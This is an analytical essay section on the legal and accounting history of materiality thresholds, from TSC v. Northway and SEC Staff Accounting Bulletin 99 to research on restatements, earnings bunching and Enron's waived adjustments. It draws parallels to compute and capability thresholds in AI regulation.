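The legal definition of materiality comes from a dispute over a merger. In 1969 National Industries bought 34 per cent of the voting shares in TSC Industries and put several of its executives on TSC's board, according to Quimbee's case summary, *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc*. The board approved a merger plan, and the two companies issued a joint proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they are voting on. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over facts missing from the statement.

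In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's test, which asked whether a reasonable shareholder *might* consider the missing facts important. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the Court that this bar was too low. Almost anything might matter to somebody, and companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in an "avalanche of trivial information" (quoted in LexPlug's *TSC Indus., Inc. v. Northway, Inc*). The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important, because it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

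Whether an omitted fact is material depends on the total mix of information available to shareholders. Suppose a company doesn't mention that one of its directors owns a supplier. Repeating this would add little if the annual report had already disclosed it, but if nobody outside the boardroom knew, it could change how shareholders see the company's deal with that supplier.

Twelve years later the Court considered when events that may never happen are material. Basic, which had been discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering, publicly denied it three times. Quimbee's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* recounts that shareholders who had sold their shares at what they considered artificially low prices then sued. Some courts had treated merger talks as material only once the two sides agreed on the price and structure of the deal. The Supreme Court rejected this bright line because it excluded information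 that could be important to investors. It held that whether merger talks are material depends on how probable the merger is and how significant it would be for the company.

The Court gave no formula, but a rough calculation shows the idea:

importance of an uncertain event ≈ probability × effect if it happens

On this reckoning, a merger that has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead and would add $20 to the share price is worth $2 a share. A supply contract that is 90 per cent certain and would add 50 cents is worth 45 cents. Under the rejected test, the merger would not have counted until the two sides agreed. The calculation has the same weakness as a risk threshold for AI, because somebody has to estimate the probability.

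### Why accountants liked the percentage

Neither case sets a dollar threshold for which errors accountants should correct. Many accountants instead used a rule of thumb, described in the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), that a misstatement of less than 5 per cent wasn't material unless the circumstances were particularly bad, such as senior managers stealing from the company.

A five per cent cut-off has clear advantages. If a company earns $100 million before tax, its finance staff and its auditor both know in advance that they can leave an error of $4.9 million but not one of $5.1 million. Two auditors with the same figures will reach the same answer, and an investor comparing two companies knows that both tolerated errors up to the same share of profit. The rule also costs almost nothing to apply, because a junior accountant can do the division without legal advice.

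The 5 per cent rule was less precise than it looked because accountants compared errors with different figures, such as revenue, profit, total assets or individual lines in the accounts. A $3 million error is 3 per cent of a $100 million profit but only 0.3 per cent of $1 billion in revenue.

Some judges accepted the reasoning behind the rule. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, a legal analysis of the bulletin, describes courts that had treated amounts between 1 and 10 per cent as too small to matter. In *Parnes v. Gateway 2000*, a federal appeals court heard a claim that a computer company had overstated its assets by $6.8 million, or 2 per cent. The court considered the kind of investment as well as the percentage, and decided that the difference wouldn't have put off a reasonable investor in a risky, fast-growing company.

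The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, had considered a general formula in 1980 but refused to adopt one because it thought no general standard could capture everything an experienced person takes into account. It did accept numbers for particular purposes, such as the SEC rules that required a company to disclose details of money owed to it by an officer or principal shareholder once the amount reached $20,000 or 1 per cent of total assets. FASB described such figures as minimums, so a smaller debt could still be material.

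Accountants habitually used the 5 per cent cut-off to decide that an item *didn't* matter. This is much riskier than using a cut-off to decide that an item does matter, because it gives a company a reason to keep its errors just under 5 per cent.

### Levitt's complaint

Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, made this objection in *The "Numbers Game"* (Levitt, 1998), a speech at New York University in September 1998. Companies were under great pressure to meet the *consensus estimate*, the average of the profit forecasts that stock market analysts publish. Levitt described a large American company that missed its estimate by one cent a share and lost more than 6 per cent of its market value in a day. He listed five accounting tricks that companies used to avoid such falls, and the fourth was the abuse of materiality.

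He complained that some companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then excuse them as too small to matter. He asked why, in that case, they worked so hard to create them. A small error matters a good deal if it adds the last cent a company needs to meet the consensus earnings estimate. He cited a Fortune 500 company whose auditors had told it about a significant error, but which used a ceiling of 6 per cent of earnings to justify leaving the error in its accounts.

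Levitt didn't name that company or estimate how many others did the same, so his speech doesn't show how common the trick was. But he had reasons to worry about company accounts in general. CNN Money (1999) reported that SEC staff had been investigating Cendant, Sunbeam, Waste Management and several other large companies. Levitt told his staff to write guidance on materiality, and they published the bulletin eleven months later.

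### What the bulletin changed

The SEC's staff said that managers and auditors may not assume an error is immaterial just because it falls below a set percentage. Exclusive reliance on any percentage, they wrote, "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". In their invented example, a company's errors together overstate its net income by 4 per cent, or two cents a share, and the managers and the auditor conclude that the accounts are acceptable because no item is wrong by more than 5 per cent.

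The regulators still let accountants start from the assumption that an error below 5 per cent was unlikely to be material, but accountants then had to consider the circumstances. The staff listed nine circumstances that might make a small misstatement material. The table applies each of them to a company whose true pre-tax earnings were $100 million and which misstated an item by $3 million.

| Circumstance in the bulletin | How a $3 million misstatement could matter |
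|---|---|
| The item can be measured precisely | The error is in the cash balance, not in an estimate of future warranty claims |
| It masks a change in earnings or another trend | Profit fell from $101 million to $100 million, but the company reports a rise to $103 million |
| It hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | Analysts expected $103 million |
| It turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | A quarterly loss of $1 million becomes a profit of $2 million |
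| It affects an important part of the business | A new division that managers call the company's future earned $4 million and reports $7 million |
| It affects compliance with regulation | The company seems to hold the minimum capital its regulator requires but is $1 million short |
| It affects compliance with a loan or other contract | The bank can demand its money back if profit falls below $102 million |
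| It increases managers' pay | Executives get bonuses only if profit reaches $103 million |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | The company recorded a $3 million bribe as consultancy fees |

No single circumstance settles the question, and the list isn't complete. The staff also told accountants to consider errors both individually and together.

The third row is the case that worried Levitt, and it is worth working through. Suppose the company pays tax at 25 per cent and has 75 million shares. Its true profit after tax is $75 million, or $1.00 a share. Analysts expect $1.03. Shortly before the year ends, managers record a sale that they won't complete until January, which adds $3 million to pre-tax profit. Reported profit after tax is now

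$103 million × 0.75 = $77.25 million, or $1.03 a share

The error is 3 per cent of pre-tax profit, so it passes the 5 per cent test. But it makes the company appear to have met its forecast exactly when it missed by three cents. If the shares trade at 20 times true earnings, the company is worth $1.5 billion. A fall of 6 per cent, like the one Levitt described, would cost its shareholders $90 million, thirty times the size of the error.

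Now suppose that analysts had expected 95 cents, and that the $3 million error was an overlooked supplier's bill. The company would have beaten the forecast with or without the error. Unless another circumstance on the list applied, the accountants could reasonably conclude that the error was immaterial. The percentage is the same in both cases, so the staff thought it couldn't determine materiality on its own.

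The bulletin covers errors that someone has already found. It doesn't cover how auditors should plan their search. FindLaw points out that auditing standards accept that auditors can't ordinarily design procedures to catch errors that are important for reasons other than size. Auditors therefore still need a number when they decide how closely to look.

This limits what AI regulators can learn from the episode. Heim and Koessler want to use a compute threshold for planning, to select which models a developer must test, and nothing in the bulletin counts against that. The bulletin is a much better precedent against letting a developer disregard a dangerous test result because the model took only 9 × 10^25 operations to train. California's definition of a frontier model excludes such a model whatever the test shows. Under the EU's rules, it would already be presumed to pose systemic risk, because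 its training compute is well above their threshold of 10^25 operations.

### Deliberate small errors

Managers who misstate an item on purpose presumably think investors will care about the result. The SEC's staff therefore treated intent as evidence of materiality, and as especially strong evidence if the aim was to manage reported earnings. But they did not treat every deliberate error as material. This is consistent with *Basic*, where the Supreme Court rejected the idea that denying the merger talks had made them material. A false statement breaks the anti-fraud rule only if the fact it misrepresents was itself important.

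The staff also relied on a separate duty that doesn't depend on materiality. American law requires listed companies to keep records accurate "in reasonable detail", meaning the detail that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs. A deliberate error can break this rule even if no investor would care about it.

To judge whether leaving an error uncorrected is reasonable, a company considers how significant it is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct, and how clear the accounting rules are. Harold Williams, a former SEC chairman, said in 1981 that companies shouldn't ordinarily spend thousands of dollars "conserving hundreds". In the worked example, managers could have removed the January sale with a single entry, and the rules on when to record a sale were presumably clear, so the managers would have had no good reason to leave the error in.

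A deliberate error, unlike an ordinary clerical slip, can also create duties for the auditor. If the error is an illegal act, the auditor must tell the appropriate managers and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. The auditor may also have to check the rest of the accounts more closely or consider resigning.

Together, these rules remove much of the benefit of staying below the threshold. An AI law can't copy them directly, because recording a sale too early is a misstatement whatever its size, while a training run that ends just short of 10^26 operations involves no misstatement. To discourage developers from stopping there, legislators have to make it an offence or remove the benefit.

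### Certainty, hindsight and cost

The bulletin's critics thought it had replaced a clear rule with an ambiguous one. A company that followed the 5 per cent rule knew when it published its accounts whether a misstatement counted as material. Under the bulletin, an SEC official or a shareholder's lawyer could dispute managers' honest judgement months later, after the share price had fallen. The critics expected companies to become liable for innocent mistakes of judgement, and wanted a clearer standard.

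The staff's own text gave some grounds for concern. The staff warned that they might not always accept a company's reasoning, and that a disagreement after publication could have severe consequences. They advised companies to consult them beforehand.

The bulletin partly protects managers from being judged in hindsight by how share prices moved. The staff called the market's likely reaction "too blunt an instrument to be depended on" by itself, and required managers to consider a large reaction only if they expected one. But an error could still be material even if they hadn't expected the market to react.

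Cost was the other complaint. If an auditor finds 40 small errors, checking each against nine circumstances means 360 judgements, before anyone considers how the errors combine. The staff replied in a footnote that the bulletin shouldn't raise costs because it didn't change the law. That isn't very convincing, because accountants had been using the percentage whatever the law required, and replacing it with a slower method costs money. FindLaw observed at the time that the staff had presumably meant to change people's behaviour. IR Impact's *Material things* (1999) similarly noted that commentators spoke of "sweeping change", although the bulletin only clarified existing rules.

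Some critics argued that the SEC may have removed the need to prove materiality in fraud cases. This seems overstated, because the duty to keep accurate records came from an act of Congress already in force, and SEC staff noted that courts had generally not let private investors sue under it.

In March 2024, experts told the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee how the bulletin had worked over 25 years. The journalist Soyoung Ho (2024) reported in *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* that they broadly supported it. John White, a former head of the SEC division that oversees company disclosures, had asked many people whether anything in the bulletin's list of circumstances was missing or out of date, and nobody had suggested anything. Lynn Turner, the bulletin's main architect and the SEC's chief accountant when it came out, blamed most of the remaining problems on weak oversight,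 governance and enforcement.

Turner was defending his own work, White was describing conversations rather than a study, and neither answered the complaint about cost. Their evidence does suggest that a list of circumstances can last, since the 1999 list still seemed complete in 2024. A compute threshold can lose much of its meaning in two or three years. The panel was less confident about the people applying the list. Preeti Choudhary, an accounting professor at the University of Arizona, warned that managers can use their discretion opportunistically.

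The best new argument came from Joseph Grundfest, a law professor and former SEC commissioner. He imagined an employee who steals $50,000 from a company with $500 billion in assets. The theft is a ten-millionth of the assets, so no percentage rule would catch it. Grundfest asked what else an employee could steal if the company's controls allowed that. He thought Wells Fargo had made the mistake of judging misconduct by its relative size when its employees created fake customer accounts. Thousands of accounts seemed trivial beside the bank's many millions, so people inside could tell themselves that the board didn't need to know.

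By the same reasoning, a theft of model weights shows that someone got past the developer's security, even if the thief hasn't hurt anyone.

### The bulletin since 1999

The bulletin gives the views of SEC staff and isn't a Commission rule, so courts don't have to follow it. But the federal appeals court in New York found it persuasive in *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities* (2000), and revived a lawsuit that a lower court had dismissed because the disputed amount was less than 2 per cent of revenue. In *Litwin v. Blackstone* (2011), the same court let investors go ahead with a lawsuit over amounts below 5 per cent, partly because those amounts concerned an especially important part of the firm's business.

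The bulletin was still on the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletins* list in January 2025, with no sign that it had been withdrawn. The SEC's more recent work on materiality mostly concerns disclosure requirements and aims to reduce companies' paperwork. In March 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, told companies that they need to share only material details about their income taxes, even if those taxes pass the numerical thresholds in a 2023 accounting rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Stresses Materiality in Corporate Income Tax Disclosures* (2026).

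Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has gone further by ordering a full review of Regulation S-K, the main set of rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2026). The Society for Corporate Governance's *SEC Chair Atkins Highlights Financial Materiality* (2026) reports that the review includes a possible "materiality overlay", which would let companies leave out immaterial information even if a specific rule asks for it. In November 2026 the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed making the rules on executive pay more "principles-based". None of these steps relaxes the test for errors. The agency also set up a specialised unit in August to pursue accounting fraud, according to Cohn's *SEC creates accounting unit in Enforcement* (2026).

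Levitt's staff used judgement to include items below a numerical threshold, while Atkins's SEC is using it to excuse items above one. Judgement can therefore make a threshold stricter or looser, depending on which side of it regulators allow judgement. The EU's AI Act allows it on both sides, through designation below the threshold and a rebuttable presumption above it, while California's compute threshold doesn't allow it on either side.

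## Does judgement do better than a number?

The SEC's staff wanted accountants to use judgement so that small but serious errors would no longer slip through. Companies also used it to argue that large errors didn't matter, which the 1999 bulletin hadn't discussed. Researchers have since studied the arguments companies made, the limits auditors chose, and the effect of executives' pay on both.

### Reissue or revision

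When a company finds an error in its published accounts, how prominently it must tell investors depends on whether it judges the error material. If the error was material to the earlier accounts, the company has to reissue them and file a public notice warning investors not to rely on the old ones. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement.

If the error wasn't material to any earlier year, the company may be able to revise the old figures in its next report, where they appear beside the new ones for comparison. Suppose a company that earns $100 million a year overstated its profit by $2 million in each of the last five years. Taking the whole $10 million off this year's profit would make the year look 10 per cent worse than it was, so the company corrects each past year instead. This "little r" restatement comes with a footnote but no warning notice, and investors can easily miss it. In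 *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson found that 83 per cent of the companies in a sample of revisions had not labelled the corrected statements.

For smaller errors, a company can make a *catch-up adjustment*, which puts the whole correction into the current year and leaves the old figures unchanged. It can also leave an immaterial error uncorrected.

### What companies told the SEC

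SEC staff sometimes write to a company to ask why it considered an error immaterial, and the letters later become public. Acito and colleagues started with 2,748 revisions and catch-up adjustments that companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015. The SEC had asked for an explanation of 116 of them, or 4.2 per cent, and the researchers could read 108 of the replies.

The food company Sara Lee, for example, took $12 million off its 2009 profit to correct tax and other errors. When the SEC asked about them, Sara Lee sent a 13-page reply. The errors exceeded 5 per cent of net income in several periods, but Sara Lee concluded that they wouldn't have changed a reasonable reader's judgement, and the SEC asked no further questions.

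Errors of that size were normal in these letters. Among the 76 cases where the company gave the error as a percentage of earnings, the median was 23.7 per cent in the worst-affected period, and three-quarters were at least 7.9 per cent. Internal manuals at six of the eight biggest audit firms point staff to 5 per cent of pre-tax income as the overall limit. The SEC tended to ask about larger and more complicated errors, so these figures overstate the size of a typical "immaterial" error. But they show that a company could go well past 5 per cent and still persuade its auditor that the error was immaterial.

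Companies were mostly open about the percentages. Acito and colleagues found no sign that they left the worst quarters or years out of their replies. But companies often argued that the error looked bigger than it was because profit had been abnormally low in the affected period.

The researchers tested 69 such claims by comparing the supposedly low figure with the company's own average over the previous three years. In 15 cases the figure was at or above the average. Three of those companies were close to breaking even, which is a recognised excuse, so 12 claims (17 per cent) looked suspect. Comparing the figure with the periods just before and after raised the number of suspect claims to 18 (26 per cent). Most of the claims held up. But the SEC didn't challenge any of the 69, even though anyone with the company's past accounts could have done the same check.

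The SEC questioned 17 of the 108 explanations. In ten cases it only asked for more detail. In the other seven it disagreed with the company, but then accepted the company's view in four. Of the remaining three companies, one filed the warning notice, and one refused and faced no further action. The third case ended without a recorded response from the SEC.

Companies that admitted that one of the bulletin's nine circumstances counted against them were more likely to be questioned. About 53 per cent of the questioned explanations contained such an admission, against 13 per cent of the rest. With only 17 challenges, this is weak evidence that candour can make a challenge more likely. When companies discussed only some of the nine circumstances, they most often left out whether the item could be measured precisely, a circumstance that tends to count against them.

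The SEC had a reason to limit its challenges to managers. Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal* reports Acito's view that frequent challenges could make managers too conservative and lead to unnecessary restatements. In 2008, an SEC advisory committee had worried that too many small restatements were confusing investors.

### The limits auditors choose

The dollar limits that auditors set before they start work are normally confidential. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) uses limits obtained from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms. The data cover 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 companies, inspected between 2005 and 2015.

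The most common figure was 5 per cent of pre-tax income, but the figures varied a lot. Differences in companies' income, revenue and assets explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the dollar amounts, and the weight of each depended on circumstances such as how well the company was performing. Auditors' judgement therefore followed a pattern, though a more complicated one than a single percentage.

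The researchers then worked out a normal range for each company and looked at where its auditor's figure fell within it. A figure near the top is "looser", since the auditor tolerates larger errors. For example, if a company's normal range is $3 million to $8 million, an auditor who chooses $8 million can do less testing than one who chooses $3 million.

Looser limits went with fewer hours of audit work, lower fees and smaller proposed corrections. Smaller corrections could mean that those companies made fewer mistakes. But in extreme cases, looser limits also went with more restatements, which suggests that some auditors had missed errors. The study can't prove this. Its results also may not apply to every company, because the Board chooses risky audits to inspect.

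After an auditor finds an error, managers can use discretion again in deciding whether to record the proposed correction or waive it. *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper) found that waived corrections were linked to material misstatements and to incentives to meet earnings targets, the same pressure that Levitt had complained about. *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2021) found that even errors that companies corrected as immaterial predicted later errors, both material and immaterial, as well as weak internal controls and further letters from the SEC.

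### Bonuses and clawbacks

A company that reissues its accounts risks a fall in its share price, lawsuits and closer attention from regulators. Its executives may also have to return bonuses that were based on the wrong figures, under a rule called a *clawback*.

Suppose an executive's bonus is 1 per cent of pre-tax profit, and the company reported $110 million when the true figure was $100 million. The bonus was $100,000 too high. Under many companies' older policies, the executive had to repay the excess if the company reissued its accounts, but not if it only revised them. Managers therefore had a personal reason to judge the error immaterial.

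Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, found that 29 per cent of revisions were suspect, meaning that they met at least one common test of materiality. Suspect revisions were 15 to 29 per cent more likely when managers faced a clawback for reporting a restatement. The effect was especially strong when the clawback policy didn't require misconduct and when the correction greatly reduced past profit. Her 2019 summary of an earlier version, *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that the effect was stronger when more of the chief executive's pay depended on performance.

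Meeting one test doesn't prove that a company chose the wrong label, since a 6 per cent error in a poor year may be unimportant. But the unimportance of some errors wouldn't explain why suspect revisions were more common where managers had bonuses to lose.

The scandal over backdated share options shows how far this can go. Some companies recorded option grants as if they had been made on an earlier day, when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable to the executives who received them. *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting* (Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins, 2019) found that nearly nine in ten companies that appeared to have done this on a material scale never restated their accounts. Those that did restate had more independent boards and were more likely to have a finance chief who hadn't taken part.

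Auditors' own incentives can affect their judgement. Christensen, Schmardebeck and Seidel (2022), in *Do Auditors' Incentives Affect Materiality Assessments of Prior-period Misstatements?*, found that auditors judged past errors less material when they faced a greater risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputation, or when the client was important to them. They did so only when the size of the error left real room for judgement. A number can therefore limit bias even if it doesn't decide the question, because an error far outside the usual range is harder to dismiss as immaterial.

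Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, warned in *Assessing Materiality* (Munter, 2022) that a company's assessment of whether an error is material is not objective if it is influenced by a wish to avoid a clawback, a lawsuit or a fall in the share price. Some analyses his staff had seen appeared biased towards finding errors immaterial. Companies had argued that investors ignored the figures in question, or that other companies had made the same error.

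Munter also objected to companies arguing that a large error was immaterial because none of the nine circumstances in the 1999 bulletin applied. He didn't rule out such arguments, but said they become harder to sustain as the error grows. His statement gave the views of SEC staff and had no legal force.

He noted that revisions had risen from about 35 per cent of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 per cent in 2020. The rise could reflect more aggressive judgements, or better controls that left fewer serious errors to find. The trend has since reversed. The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* counts 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022 and finds that the share of full reissues fell from 28 to 18 per cent over the first seven years, then rose to 38 per cent in 2022.

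The SEC changed the incentive later that year. Under its *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), listed companies must have a policy to recover excess bonus pay from executive officers for the three years before a restatement, whoever was at fault. The rule also covers revisions, which Covington's *SEC Requires Clawback Policies* (2022) calls the most significant change from the SEC's 2015 proposal. The executive in the example would now owe $100,000 under either label. But managers can still benefit from judging an error small enough for a catch-up adjustment, which doesn't restate earlier accounts and so doesn't trigger recovery.

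### The case for judgement

A fixed percentage would also misclassify some errors. The $3 million error that lets a company meet its forecast would fall below the threshold, as would Grundfest's $50,000 theft. Some trivial errors would exceed it. If a company normally earns $50 million but makes only $1 million in a bad year, an error of $237,000 is 23.7 per cent of that year's profit but less than half a per cent of a normal year's. The largest percentage in the letters that Acito and colleagues read was 4,250 per cent, which was almost certainly due more to a tiny profit than to an enormous error.

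The researchers calculated how much errors affected earnings in 154 quarters and years that companies had revised. The effect exceeded 5 per cent in 78 of them. In about half of those, profit was abnormally low or close to zero, which makes even a small error large in percentage terms. The other half are harder to defend. One likely explanation is that auditors are more lenient about past years than about the year they are auditing. Across the wider database, errors exceeded 5 per cent in 25.9 per cent of the past years that companies revised, compared with 12.6 per cent of the current years in which they made catch-up adjustments.

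A better number could deal with some of these cases. If a rule compared errors with average profit over three years, one bad year would matter much less and nobody would need to decide whether that year was abnormal, but no average would have caught the theft.

There is also evidence that companies take the official criteria seriously. *Materiality Decisions and the Correction of Accounting Errors*, an earlier study of lease accounting errors by Acito, Burks and Johnson, found that an error's size and the other circumstances listed in the guidance explained much of how companies chose between correction methods. What other companies had already done also seemed to matter a lot. Following other companies makes decisions more consistent, but it can also spread a lenient practice.

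None of these studies compares judgement with a strictly enforced percentage, so they can't show which would have produced better accounts overall. They do show that judgement can cover cases a percentage misses, and that companies have often used judgement to excuse errors the percentage would have caught.

### Discretion in AI rules

AI developers have similar discretion when they set their own capability thresholds and grade their own models. A developer that finds its model below a threshold can avoid expensive safeguards or a delayed release, much as an executive could keep a bonus by calling an error immaterial. The accounting evidence suggests that developers will tend to use this discretion in their own favour unless someone else reviews how they use it.

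Suppose a model scores above a developer's limit on a biology test, and the developer says the questions were unusually easy. That may be true, just as most of the claims about low profits were plausible. Acito and colleagues could check those claims because listed companies publish their past profits. To check the developer's claim, a reviewer would need the model's answers and earlier models' scores on the same questions, which developers generally don't have to publish.

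The reviewer also needs enough independence and expertise to disagree. Christensen and colleagues found that an audit firm's incentives affected even the partners in its professional practice group, who don't run the audit themselves. A separate team inside an AI company may therefore not be independent enough. Illinois will require an outside auditor, but the developer will choose and pay it. Few developers are large enough to need an auditor, so each is likely to be an important client.

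The accounting evidence on the effect of fees is mixed. *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements* (Keune and Johnstone, 2012) found that auditors who earned higher fees were less likely to let managers waive material errors, perhaps because they had more reputation to protect. Audit committees with more financial expertise were also less likely to allow such waivers. For AI, the second finding supports putting people who understand dangerous-capability tests on the board committee that receives the results.

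Review also does little if the reviewer almost never overrules anyone, as the SEC's letters show. The EU's rebuttable presumption partly avoids this problem because the provider has to persuade the Commission. In California, a large developer can decide that a model is below one of the developer's own capability thresholds without any official having to agree.

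## Do firms stop just below the cut-off?

When a published number determines whether a rule applies, a company can plan ahead to avoid the rule, rather than argue that it shouldn't apply, as it could if the decision were discretionary. If many companies plan this way, an unusual number of them will be just on the favourable side of the cut-off, a pattern economists call *bunching*. Researchers have looked for bunching in company profits for decades, and their methods show what it would take to find it among AI models.

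### How researchers detect bunching

France places extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and economists have found unusually many French firms just below that size. To see how the test works, suppose a country with the same rule has 540 firms with 46 employees, 520 with 47 and 500 with 48. The number falls by 20 with each extra employee, so a researcher would expect about 480 firms with 49 employees and 460 with 50. Instead, the researcher finds 640 with 49 and 300 with 50, then the expected 440 with 51.

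There are 160 more firms than expected just below the cut-off and 160 fewer at it. Chance would typically move a count of 480 by about 22 (its square root), so it is very unlikely to explain the difference. Probably about 160 firms decided not to hire a fiftieth employee, or reported one fewer than they had.

The test doesn't show which firms stayed at 49 employees to avoid the cut-off. Of the 640 firms with 49 employees, 480 would have been that size anyway, so an inspector who accused one at random would be wrong three times out of four. The test also works only if the counts would otherwise follow a smooth curve. If 49 were a common size for some unrelated reason, the excess wouldn't be evidence of avoidance.

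### Small losses that became small profits

In the best-known accounting study of this kind, *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (1997), Burgstahler and Dichev found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits. They also found unusually few small falls in profit from one year to the next, and unusually many small rises. They concluded that companies manage their reported earnings to avoid losses and declines.

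In *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) explain why the gap should appear close to zero. Reporting a profit instead of a loss brings a company a roughly fixed benefit, such as better terms from lenders and suppliers, but larger increases in reported profit cost more to achieve. Suppose avoiding a loss is worth $3 million to a company. If raising its profit by $1 million would cost $500,000 and raising it by $10 million would cost $8 million, the company will avoid reporting a $1 million loss but will report a $10 million one. It might raise its profit through accounting choices or by changing the business itself, for instance by postponing repairs.

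Large companies can usually shift their reported profit by more than small ones can, partly because auditors often set materiality limits as a percentage of earnings, sales or assets. At a large company, a bigger questionable accounting choice can stay within the limit. The tolerance for small errors therefore helps companies get past a different cut-off, the one between loss and profit.

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, objected that the researchers' methods could produce the same pattern. To compare companies of different sizes, researchers often divide profit by share price or by the company's market value. But investors tend to value loss-making companies lower. If one company earns 10 cents a share and trades at $10, while another loses 10 cents a share and trades at $4, dividing by share price gives a profit of 1 per cent and a loss of 2.5 per cent. Scaling therefore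 moves losses further from zero than profits of the same size, which can leave a gap just below zero even if nobody has manipulated anything.

The choice of companies can have a similar effect if a database is more likely to leave out those with small losses. Durtschi and Easton concluded that the shape of the distribution can't by itself be evidence of earnings management, and they offered further evidence for this four years later (Durtschi and Easton, 2009).

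Burgstahler and Chuk replied that these tests had hidden the pattern by using the same intervals for large and small companies. Researchers draw the distribution by sorting profits into intervals and counting the companies in each. If every interval is $100,000 wide, companies that can shift their profit by $5 million might come from any of the 50 intervals just below zero, so the gap they leave is spread too thinly to see. A tiny company may be unable to shift its profit by even close to $100,000. In Burgstahler and Chuk's data, which cover 1990 to 2009, the median company in the smallest quarter had a market value of $7.5 million, compared with almost $2 billion in the largest quarter.

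When they widened the intervals in proportion to company size, they found a statistically significant break at zero in the three larger quarters of companies by size, even without dividing profit by anything. The evidence for the smallest companies was inconclusive. In *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling*, Jorgensen, Lee and Rock (2014) instead compared matched pairs of companies to avoid sample selection problems, and also rejected the objection.

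The most persuasive evidence is a study by Gilliam and colleagues, described by Burgstahler and Chuk, which found that the break at zero disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on company accounts. Scaling or sample selection could explain this only if one of them had also changed in 2002, and Gilliam and colleagues found no such change. Burgstahler and Chuk also cite a survey in which 99.4 per cent of finance chiefs believed that at least some companies manage their earnings. This is weaker evidence, because finance chiefs could believe that even if they thought the practice was rare.

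Other explanations remain possible, including taxes and ordinary changes in profits over time. Degiannakis and colleagues (2023), in *An alternative approach to detect earnings management*, tested for breaks with a different statistical technique and agreed with Burgstahler and Dichev. They also cite research on companies near the debt limits in their loan contracts, whose results depended on how wide the researchers made the intervals. Durtschi and Easton were right that an odd shape isn't enough to show manipulation. The case for manipulation is convincing mainly because the break weakens or disappears when companies have less to gain from manipulating their profits.

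### The missing 4s

Rounding creates a much finer cut-off. Companies report earnings per share in whole cents, so 13.4 cents becomes 13 and 13.5 becomes 14. A company with 75 million shares earning 13.4 cents a share needs only another $75,000 of profit to report an extra cent. That is less than 1 per cent of its total earnings of about $10 million, far below any usual materiality limit.

If companies nudge their earnings this way, the digit 4 should be unusually rare in the tenths-of-a-cent position. Nadya Malenko and former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest studied this shortage, which they call "quadrophobia". Econlife (2018), an economics blog, gives the example of Dell, whose earnings reportedly had no 4 in that position from 1988 to 2006. The SEC has since used similar analysis to find companies worth investigating.

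If each digit were equally likely, the chance of seeing no 4 in 72 quarters would be

0.9^72 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000

Among 5,000 companies with equally long records, two or three would have no 4s by luck alone, even though such a record looks damning for a single company. A missing digit is therefore a good reason to ask for a company's accounting entries and read them before deciding whether to fine it.

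### What Enron's auditor let pass

If a company can choose what to divide by, it can get below a percentage threshold without reducing the amount being measured. In 1997 the energy company Enron reported net income of $105 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had proposed corrections totalling $51 million, nearly half that figure, but Enron declined to make them. Andersen judged the amount immaterial and approved the accounts.

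According to Sequence Inc., a blog quoting a book about Enron, the dispute was over a supply contract that Enron was acquiring through its merger with Portland General and wanted to count as income immediately. Andersen's partners, led by David Duncan, decided that it shouldn't, but Enron's Richard Causey rejected their advice. Andersen put the item on a list of proposed adjustments, and Duncan then argued that it was immaterial when viewed in a particular way. The blog treats the $51 million as one transaction, whereas Andersen spoke of several adjustments.

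C. E. Andrews, Andersen's global head of auditing, explained the decision to senators on 18 December 2001, two weeks after Enron filed for bankruptcy (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 107-724*). Enron had taken large one-off charges in 1997, so the auditors had considered its "normalized" income, meaning what it would have earned without them. Andrews said the adjustments came to less than 8 per cent of that income. He supported this by citing Enron's higher profits of $453 million, $520 million and $584 million in the three previous years.

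The percentage changes a great deal with the figure chosen for comparison.

| Comparison figure | Amount | $51 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 net income with the corrections made | $54 million | 94% |
| 1997 net income as reported | $105 million | 49% |
| Average net income, 1994–1996 | $519 million | 9.8% |
| Net income in 1996 | $584 million | 8.7% |
| Andersen's normalised income | More than $637 million | Less than 8% |

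The last amount comes from Andrews's percentage, because $51 million is 8 per cent of about $637 million. Andersen's benchmark must therefore have been higher than the profit in any of the three years he cited. The benchmark may have been a fair estimate of a normal year, since adding back genuine one-off charges is a recognised method. But every comparison in the table gives a higher percentage than Andersen's, and even "less than 8 per cent" could be well above the usual 5.

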